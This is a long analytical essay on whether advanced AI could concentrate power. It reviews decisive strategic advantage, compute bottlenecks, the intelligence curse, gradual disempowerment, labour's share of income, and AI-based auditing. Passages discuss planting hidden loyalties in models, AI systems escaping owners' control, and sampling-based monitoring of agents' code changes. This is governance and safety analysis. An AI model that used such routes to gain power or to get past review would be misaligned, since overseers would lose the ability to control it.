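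*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI spreads the way many people expect. They expect it to spread as the Industrial Revolution did, through trade and copying among many competitors, with coalitions forming against anyone who gets too far ahead. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years might be as decisive as a lead of decades was in the past, and the leader could preserve it by keeping its discoveries secret. But the argument fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast, and Kokotajlo later judged a key part of it to be flawed.

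The leaks are hard to predict. AI would help companies protect their secrets, but it would also help rivals steal them or work them out. A company that sells access to its best model lets competitors study what it can do and train their own models on its answers. The company could keep the model to itself, but then it would give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

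Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leader could, without threatening anyone, become so much richer than everyone else that the others no longer mattered. The article is openly speculative, and it notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up economic growth much.

Two economies that both grow by 3 per cent a year keep the same relative size. This could change if AI and robots could do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more machines. Its growth rate would rise as it grew, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

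Forethought's simplest version of this makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If an economy starts with output Y₀, its output after time t is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is the same constant for every country. Suppose that one economy is twice as large as another. By the time the larger one has doubled, it is three times as large as the other. By the time it has grown tenfold, it is eleven times as large.

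Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Forethought thinks a country could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain from AI would lift the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

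However, no country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be very expensive. Forethought imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country that expected its economy to double every year or faster might accept that loss, since it would soon recover, or it might threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

Copying is a harder problem for the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology invented elsewhere. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, even though they would be competing fiercely for those sales. For example, an American AI company might earn a fortune by telling German factories how to build better robots, but Germany would then have those robots. Forethought concludes that the leading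 country could probably outgrow the others only if it made a determined and well-organised effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks an alliance against authoritarian countries is the most likely group to attempt this, though a small group that had seized control of the leading country might also try.

Even a successful leader might eventually lose its technological lead, because it would run out of new technology to discover while the others caught up. It could still keep an advantage by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead for a few years might claim most of the rest. It would then keep its share of resources long after its technological lead had ended.

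A company would find this much harder than a country would. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might keep for a while by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying the government or sabotaging its competitors. It would then need its own factories, machines and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. If the company bought $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year when AI first matched human workers. It later judged faster growth more plausible for a company that had just been through a software explosion, but it still considers it unlikely that the company would overtake everyone else. The government would also have strong reasons to step in.

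### Whether computing power would stop the loop

All of these routes start from a large lead, but a software explosion might never produce one. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI training methods takes a lot of computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea of a software explosion.

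The strength of this objection depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and computing power are equally important to begin with, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, its effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never raise it beyond double.

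Whitfill and Wu conclude that the feedback loop can lead to an explosion if σ and r are both above 1. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits research effort, and an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find. They think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond by using much more of it per employee. If σ is 2, for example, and pay doubles relative to the price of computing, the company should use four times as much computing per employee.

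Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of σ. When they measured computing power directly, σ was 2.58, which suggests that companies can quite easily replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

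The two methods disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. If computing power becomes half as expensive but the newest model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment on a model of that size costs five times as much. The first method uses the price of computing power, which fell. Companies bought more of it, as they would if it could replace researchers. The second uses the price of an experiment on the largest models, which rose even faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

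The data can't settle which method is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second method therefore assumes, in effect, that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. The first method's result depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1.

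Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting and stop a test as soon as the answer was clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

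Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps only if useful experiments can stay the same size. If a company can learn what it needs from a model as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, better software will let it run more and more tests. But if it has to test ideas on something close to its newest model, it won't be able to run more tests, because it will also use the better software to make that model more powerful. Small experiments could get around this, but Whitfill and Wu point out that being able to learn from them doesn't by itself change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

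A ceiling might also be so high that it made little difference at first. In the example above, effort could at most double because computing power and thinking started out equally important. If computing power had only a tenth of the weight, effort could rise almost tenfold, even with σ at 0.5. A company could build up a large lead before the ceiling slowed it down.

Theorists were still working on the problem in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour, data and computing power for training to the inputs that might run short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can take over the thinking in AI research and explicitly leaves out limits on experiments.

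If computing power were scarce, a small lead in software would be less dangerous, but a large stock of chips would be more valuable. If experiments limited the speed of research, the company with the most chips could run the most experiments, and its rivals could not make up the difference with better ideas.

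## The view that most people lose their bargaining power

Most people will never work for an AI company or have any say in which one leads, but they have some influence over society because employers need workers, shops need customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some people worry that AI will end this dependence. If it did, most people could lose that influence no matter how many AI companies there were.

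### From control of AI to control of society

One way a company could turn having the best AI into influence is by supplying labour that everyone else depends on. A business that replaces its accountants with AI needs its AI supplier as much as it used to need the accountants. Thousands of accountants rarely all want the same thing, but if only two or three companies supply the AI, they could raise their prices, refuse to serve a customer, or ask a government for favourable laws in return for continued service. Competition between a dozen equally good suppliers would protect the business from this, but it would not help the accountants who were replaced.

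The biggest customers would gain influence too. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take from a person, even by locking her up. Anyone who wants to do something large has to persuade many people to sell their labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could do the work, a billionaire or a government could buy labour without having to persuade workers, including for projects that most people would refuse to join.

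AI companies could also influence what people believe. A voter who asks a chatbot about a policy, a journalist who uses one to summarise a budget and a minister who asks one to draft a bill might all rely on the same model. Its developer could sway them all without censoring anybody, by making one option sound slightly more practical each time. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines an AI company proposing a merger that would give it 60 per cent of the computing power used for AI in the United States. The president wants to block the merger, but official forecasts, produced by AI systems that run on the company's technology, predict economic collapse, and citizens' personal AI advisers defend the deal. Either a hidden loyalty or an unintended bias could have this effect. The effect would be much harder to produce if people used competing models with different biases.

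People could lose bargaining power most directly if governments no longer needed them to enforce their rule. Soldiers and police officers have families among the people they police, so a government that mistreats the population too badly loses the support of its own forces. A shortage of staff also limits how many people a secret police force can watch, whereas AI could listen to everyone at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on the government. Such a state would not need willing recruits and would have less to fear from the rest of the population.

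### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies treat ordinary people well largely because they benefit from doing so, and that AI will remove that benefit.

Drago and Laine argue that AI will replace companies' employees from the bottom up, a process they call "pyramid replacement". When AI can do junior employees' work more cheaply, most companies will at first hire fewer juniors rather than dismiss anyone. As AI improves, they will stop hiring at the next level up, and then a recession or bad results will give them a reason to lay people off. Eventually only the top executives may be left. Companies that hold back will lose business to competitors that automate. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers or investors could slow this process.

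Excellent work is surprisingly hard to buy today, the argument continues, because talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care about something other than pay. This gives people with ability but no money a way to gain influence, for example by starting a company that investors compete to fund. If anyone with enough computing power could copy the best AI researcher or entrepreneur, investors would no longer need such people. People who were already rich would then keep their position, and hardly anyone else could join them.

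Finally, governments and companies would lose their financial reasons to invest in people. A government that lives on income tax benefits from good schools, reliable courts and a healthy workforce. A company that needs skilled staff has to pay them well. Neither would be true of a government or company that got its income from AI. A common reply is that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents might well want them, but the government would no longer have an economic reason to fund the schools.

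Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. A government that earns its money from an oil field needs engineers and a port, but has little need for a productive population. They expect AI companies to play a role like that of oil fields, collecting payments from nearly all economic activity, and governments to tax some of those payments. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine say that a rise in the corporate tax share towards these levels would show that the curse was taking hold.

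Oil states differ greatly in how well their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by how much rulers fear a revolt. Oman's ruler had to buy support, unlike Equatorial Guinea's. If surveillance and armed drones make revolts hopeless, rulers will no longer have this reason to provide for their people.

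Democracies have handled oil wealth better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Some political scientists doubt that there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no overall tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

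AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. But oil is profitable because good oil fields are scarce. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition might push its price close to the cost of running it, leaving little excess profit to tax. The government could still fund itself by taxing whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or chips. It would then have to please landlords and chip manufacturers instead of AI companies, but its incentives towards its citizens would be much the same.

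### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the people in charge are selfish. They start by observing that the economy, culture and the state broadly serve human interests, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because none of the systems can run without human work and thought.

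In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies therefore produce what people want to buy with their wages. Culture also depends on people. A harmful belief can spread widely, but it usually disappears if it destroys the communities that hold it. If AI systems could create beliefs and pass them on to one another, an idea could survive without benefiting anyone. The state also needs people to pay taxes, apply the law and keep order.

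As AI replaces people in each system, both kinds of steering weaken. A strike has no effect if the employer can do without the strikers. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another would move the problem somewhere else. If workers lost their wages, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but citizens would rely more heavily on the state just as the state came to need them less, because it would depend less on their taxes.

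At first, people might be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of economic activity, a situation Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

The two arguments differ most in what causes the loss of power and who has it afterwards. In Drago and Laine's, most people lose power because those at the top follow their own interests, and those at the top stay in control. A generous ruling group could prevent the harm, as Norway's leaders did with oil. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody needs to want the outcome. A manager hands decisions to AI because her competitors have done so, and a minister does the same because other countries have. A generous leader who refused might lose her position to someone who didn't. The powerful might also end up following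 advice they could not understand, so most people would lose influence without anyone else necessarily gaining it.

That last step is the least certain. The profits from an AI-run factory legally belong to the company's owners, so for human wishes to stop mattering altogether, the owners would have to lose control of systems that are supposed to work for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because the work would be too fast and complicated to supervise, and because some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for some essential jobs, those people would keep a good deal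 of leverage.

### How much of the economy would go to workers

Economists divide national income into labour's share (wages) and capital's share (income from owning machines, buildings, software and other productive assets). Whether more capital raises or lowers labour's share depends on how easily capital can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures this, here for all capital and labour in the economy.

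Write K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital's share / labour's share is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

As capital accumulates, its share of income falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and rises if σ is above 1. The table starts with 40 per cent of income going to capital and 60 per cent to labour.

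| Capital per worker rises | Capital's share if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20% | 59% | 76% |
| 100 times | 8% | 76% | 93% |
| 1,000 times | 3% | 87% | 99% |

Wages can rise even as labour loses some of its share of income to the owners of capital. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.5, a tenfold rise in capital per worker cuts labour's share from 60 to 41 per cent, but output roughly triples, so wages more than double.

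This calculation assumes that people get more machines but the technology stays the same. AI that takes over people's tasks changes the technology, which could lower wages. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

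Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that labour's share will eventually fall to almost nothing. They build on Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn better returns. Most economists thought this was wrong about the past. Rognlie (2016) objected that explanations based on growing amounts of capital require improbably high values of σ, and put more weight on the rising cost of housing. Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Accumulating capital has therefore made labour more valuable, just as having more hammers makes the hands that use them more valuable.

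But they think robots and AI will change this, because a robot that can do everything a worker does needs no worker to operate it. More capital would then no longer raise wages or lower returns, and nothing would stop large fortunes from growing faster than everyone else's.

In a reply titled *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. For that to happen, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital would have to go on accumulating forever. The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress also makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware lost 30 per cent of its value each year and savers wanted a 3 per cent return, every new machine would have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many already existed.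 Once new machines earned less than that, investment would stop adding to the stock of capital, perhaps when capital's share was 70 or 80 per cent.

The formula supports Albrecht's distinction. At σ = 1.5, capital's share reaches 99 per cent only if capital per worker rises more than three-million-fold. But the difference between a capital share of 80 per cent and one of 100 per cent may matter little for people's bargaining power. If labour earned 20 per cent of income and most of that went to a small group with skills AI still lacked, most people would have little valuable work to withhold.

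They also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital in every country at once, since robot factories could easily move to wherever taxes were low. Albrecht replies that if a tax reduces savers' returns, they will save less, companies will have fewer machines and wages will fall. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it would matter much less in the world Trammell and Patel have in mind, where people would earn hardly any wages.

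### Who owns the capital

Capital's share of income measures how much goes to owners, not how many owners there are. If everyone owned an equal part of every company, capital could receive all the income and everyone would still be equally rich. Countries could move towards this through public funds or by giving people shares.

Ownership is very unequal today. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for income in any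 country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could go higher, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or AI. The greatest gains may go to owners of private companies, in which most people cannot invest. These companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Inequality between countries could also last longer. Poor countries have been able to catch up by giving their workers better equipment, but this would not help if workers added nothing to what the equipment could do.

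Even widespread ownership would not fully replace bargaining power. When a worker walks out, her employer loses her labor at once. A small shareholder who is unhappy with the government can sell her shares, but somebody else will buy them and production will continue. The shareholder also depends on courts and police to protect her property.

### What employment data show so far

Large-scale replacement of workers should show up in employment figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations had stayed stable or grown. Their August 2026 update put the relative fall among young workers at 19 per cent.

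We would expect this gap early in pyramid replacement, when companies hire fewer juniors and keep everyone else. But AI may not have caused it. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. The pattern also may not spread to older workers, whose experience could be harder to replace.

Employment figures also provide little information about how income is divided between labour and capital, and no direct information about political influence. The theory is hard to test at this stage because its supporters and opponents both expect a long period in which most people keep their jobs and wages may even rise, and disagree only about whether it will last.

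### From lost wages to lost rights

If most people lost their economic value, they would still have the vote, but they might lose that too. The best-known reason to think so comes from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. A frightened ruler could promise higher wages or lower taxes, but people knew he might break the promise once the threat had passed. Giving them the vote made the promise believable, because it gave them power that would outlast the crisis. Industrialisation helped by bringing together many workers whom the economy needed and who could organise.

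Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) considers what automation would do to democracy. As Trammell and Patel summarise the worry, if ordinary people's economic power brought about democracy, people who lose that economic power may lose their political power too.

History does not match the theory perfectly. Enslaved people in the American South grew the country's most valuable export, yet they had no rights. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work without being beaten or killed. But many people have kept or gained rights with very little economic leverage. Pensioners cannot threaten to strike, but they vote in large numbers, and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. People who are too disabled to work have gained legal protections over the past half-century. Norway remained a democracy after oil revenue began to fund much of its government.

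These cases show that laws, habits and sympathy can protect people who are not economically useful. But pensioners and disabled people live among a majority who work, have parents and children, and expect to grow old, and most Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes. There has never been a country where almost nobody's work was needed, so there is no direct evidence of how long democracy would last in one.

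Drago and Laine propose developing AI that makes people more productive, so that employers and governments continue to need them. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour essential forever is hopeless. They point out that people can also have power through their ability to cause damage, and that society could find new ways to keep power widely shared, just as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit. They admit that this would take some imagination. If people's influence rested on their ability to cause damage, their rulers would have a strong reason to watch them closely.

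Trammell and Patel also argue that redistribution would become easier in a democracy, since there would be less need to reward people for working hard. A majority with no wages would have a strong reason to vote for it. But a government might ignore the vote, and this would be easier if machines had replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to keep it in power.

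## The view that influence stays spread out

The worries described so far assume that once AI can do a job, it will soon be doing it, and that whoever controls the AI will gain the influence of the people it replaced. Some people doubt this, arguing that most organisations will take decades to change how they work, that people will keep directing the machines, or that automation could create more jobs in AI research and better ways to check it. Others point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to how often the leading developer changes.

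### Why better AI need not bring more power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades and in ways that people and institutions can steer.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, or how well it performs tasks, from its power, or its ability to change the world. A system that drafts perfect contracts still can't sign one unless somebody lets it. A bank decides whether AI may move money, and a hospital decides whether it may prescribe drugs. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay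 on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about people. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, and strategic skill has little to do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will spread slowly. Researchers first develop a method, then companies turn it into products, then individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use the electrification of factories as an example. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Some institutions barely change. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology,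 despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer with the best model can change society only through thousands of banks, hospitals and ministries, each of which can refuse it, delay it or choose another supplier. Adoption would take decades, so a lead of a few months would matter little. They also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI, which would keep many people involved in its decisions. They still list concentration of power among the risks of AI as a normal technology, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would themselves concentrate control of AI.

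Their adoption figures only partly support their argument. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried one on a given day. Use rose sharply once the company made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so a single product decision changed the habits of millions of people who had been slow to change them on their own.

The most detailed opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Narayanan and Kapoor for the magazine Asterisk, the group expects progress to speed up greatly around the time AI automates AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that adoption will be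 slow. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that adoption will be slow where mistakes endanger lives, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

AI companies face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't need a licence to let Claude repair a training program, and it doesn't have to persuade cautious customers or retrain a reluctant workforce. It could automate most of its research while hospitals were still negotiating contracts to use AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that most workers will soon lose their bargaining power, but it gives us little reason to expect that many people will keep a say inside AI companies.

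Slow adoption could even make AI companies harder to check, because courts, regulators and parliaments are among the slow adopters. An agency that takes five years to buy new software might have to oversee a company that rebuilds its own tools in a month.

The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring about executives than about AI systems. An AI system may lack money, legal authority and other people's trust, but the chief executive of a large AI company already has all three. With better AI, she could stop depending on her staff, even if no one gave the AI any authority of its own.

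Narayanan and Kapoor have given recursive self-improvement more weight over time. They barely mentioned it in 2025, and they said in their guide that September that it would not produce superintelligence, because building and using powerful AI would still run into outside limits. But they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described their framework as correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

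Narayanan went further in a comment on the figures Anthropic published in September 2026 about how much of its research Claude leads. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He argues that this human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points at which to intervene. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, could destroy that balance. He also thinks regulators should focus more on such loops than on how much computing power a company uses.

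However, the work that AI can't do could fall to very few people. If fifty people did all of it, each would have more bargaining power than an ordinary researcher has now, since replacing even one would be hard, but an executive would need to win over only those fifty.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball's essay *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) examines how close AI companies are to such a closed loop. Ball works at OpenAI but says the views are his alone.

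Ball uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology being an important input in making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion would mean that a technology could plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Ball points out that even people don't do it, because although each generation leaves the next more knowledge, nobody designs better brains for their children.

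Ball finds plenty of evidence of weak recursion in AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. For example, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Somebody has to specify those tasks, and Ball suspects it is usually a researcher working towards goals set by managers and executives. He also points out that developers have bought far more computing power to run the AI that writes their code, designs experiments and generates training data. Progress that depends on such purchases is limited by how fast companies can raise money.

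He thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has, and make the best systems much more dangerous. He supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies, requiring those companies to disclose worrying incidents, and auditing their safety practices. He also wants laws to keep people in real control of AI development. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because every frontier developer relies on AI to monitor its systems and do safety research.

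If Ball is right, AI companies still depend on people to choose their goals and on investors to pay for their progress. Other analysts doubt that the process could soon sustain itself. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong for that to happen. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. In that case, investors would keep a good deal of influence, though there are far fewer large investors than researchers.

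Ball's distinction depends on whether people or machines direct the work, not on how many people do. If ten executives chose every goal for 100,000 AI agents, the recursion would still count as weak. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, almost all of it AI. A company with 5,000 employees and the equivalent of 200,000 AI workers would be less than 3 per cent human, even if it never dismissed anyone.

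Railways, one of Ball's examples, show that weak recursion can coexist with concentrated ownership. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track in the United States. Congress had set up a federal regulator in 1887, but did not give it effective authority to cap rates until 1906. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as institutions adapting, but the adaptation took almost two decades, even though everyone could see the industry's tracks and prices.

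AI research is much harder to observe. Anthropic withheld a lot of data from METR's public report, so a lack of public evidence for strong recursion is only weak evidence against it. A company could also drift towards strong recursion without anyone deciding to. It might let AI choose which bugs to fix, then which experiments to run and eventually which projects to fund, with a manager approving the choices. If she no longer understood them well enough to reject any, her approval would mean little. Ball himself insists that people must be in control in fact as well as in name, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were.

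### When automation creates jobs

Automation could also increase the number of people who work on AI. It lowers the cost of a product, and if customers then buy much more of it, the industry may need more workers.

Suppose each worker can produce g times as much, and competition reduces the price by the same factor. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to the price. If it is constant, they buy g^ε times as much when the price falls by a factor of g. Each worker now produces g times as much, so the number of workers changes by this factor:

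g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

The table shows what happens if output per worker rises fourfold.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Half |
| 1 | 4 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times | Double |

The economist James Bessen has found industries that moved from the bottom of this table to the top. During the nineteenth century, machines reduced the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth in the United States by about 98 per cent, yet the number of factory weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. Most people had owned very few clothes, so they bought far more cloth as it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the clothes they wanted, so demand hardly responded as productivity kept rising, and employment fell. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) describes the same rise and fall in employment in the American steel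 and car industries.

Demand for AI research in 2026 looks more like demand for cloth in 1830 than in 1950. Developers keep spending more on it, and none of them thinks its models are good enough. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If useful output per engineer had also risen eightfold, employment would almost triple with a demand elasticity of 1.5 and fall by about two-thirds with an elasticity of 0.5. But code is a poor measure of output. Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. The true gain is therefore probably much smaller than eightfold, so employment would rise or fall by less.

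Wages are also a smaller share of costs in AI research than in weaving. The formula assumes that they are the whole cost, but AI research needs a lot of expensive computing power. Suppose wages are a third of a research project's cost. If researchers become four times as productive and each project needs as much computing as before, the project's cost falls by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company will run about 1.5 times as many projects with about 60 per cent fewer researchers. The elasticity would have to be almost 5 to keep the number of researchers from falling. Better software could help more of them keep their jobs by making experiments cheaper.

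The argument also fails if AI takes over the whole job. After machines had removed 98 per cent of the labour from a yard of cloth, people still had to do the other 2 per cent, so making more cloth required more weavers. If machines had removed all of the labour, higher demand would not have created any work for weavers. Employment in AI research may rise for a time, but that phase could end in a few years, whereas weaving took more than a century to reach the end of it.

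*Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay by an economic historian, treats whether AI replaces or complements workers as a separate question from whether few or many people will control it. Weavers, for example, didn't control the mills, even though the mills needed their labor. Mill workers in Lowell, Massachusetts, lost a strike against a wage cut in 1834, but won some concessions in 1836 when they struck over the cost of their lodgings. A larger research staff would similarly keep some ability to refuse, provided its members did work the company needed and knew what that work was for.

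### Using AI to check AI companies

The cheap AI labour that replaces researchers could also do the work of auditors, investigators and safety reviewers. Companies now check only a sample of many kinds of records because people take too long to read them all. AI could read them all and follow up on suspicions that nobody has time to investigate today.

Automated research may also leave better records. An executive who wants an engineer to do something improper can ask in person, leaving no record. To get an AI agent to do it, she has to give the agent an instruction, which the company's computers can store along with everything the agent does in response.

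Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 changes a day to its code and training data, and five of those changes would help to build in a hidden loyalty. Twenty employees who each check 50 random changes will cover 1 per cent of them. They have only about a 5 per cent chance of looking at even one of the five. An AI reviewer could look at them all. If it has a 60 per cent chance of recognising each bad change, its chance of catching at least one is

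1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

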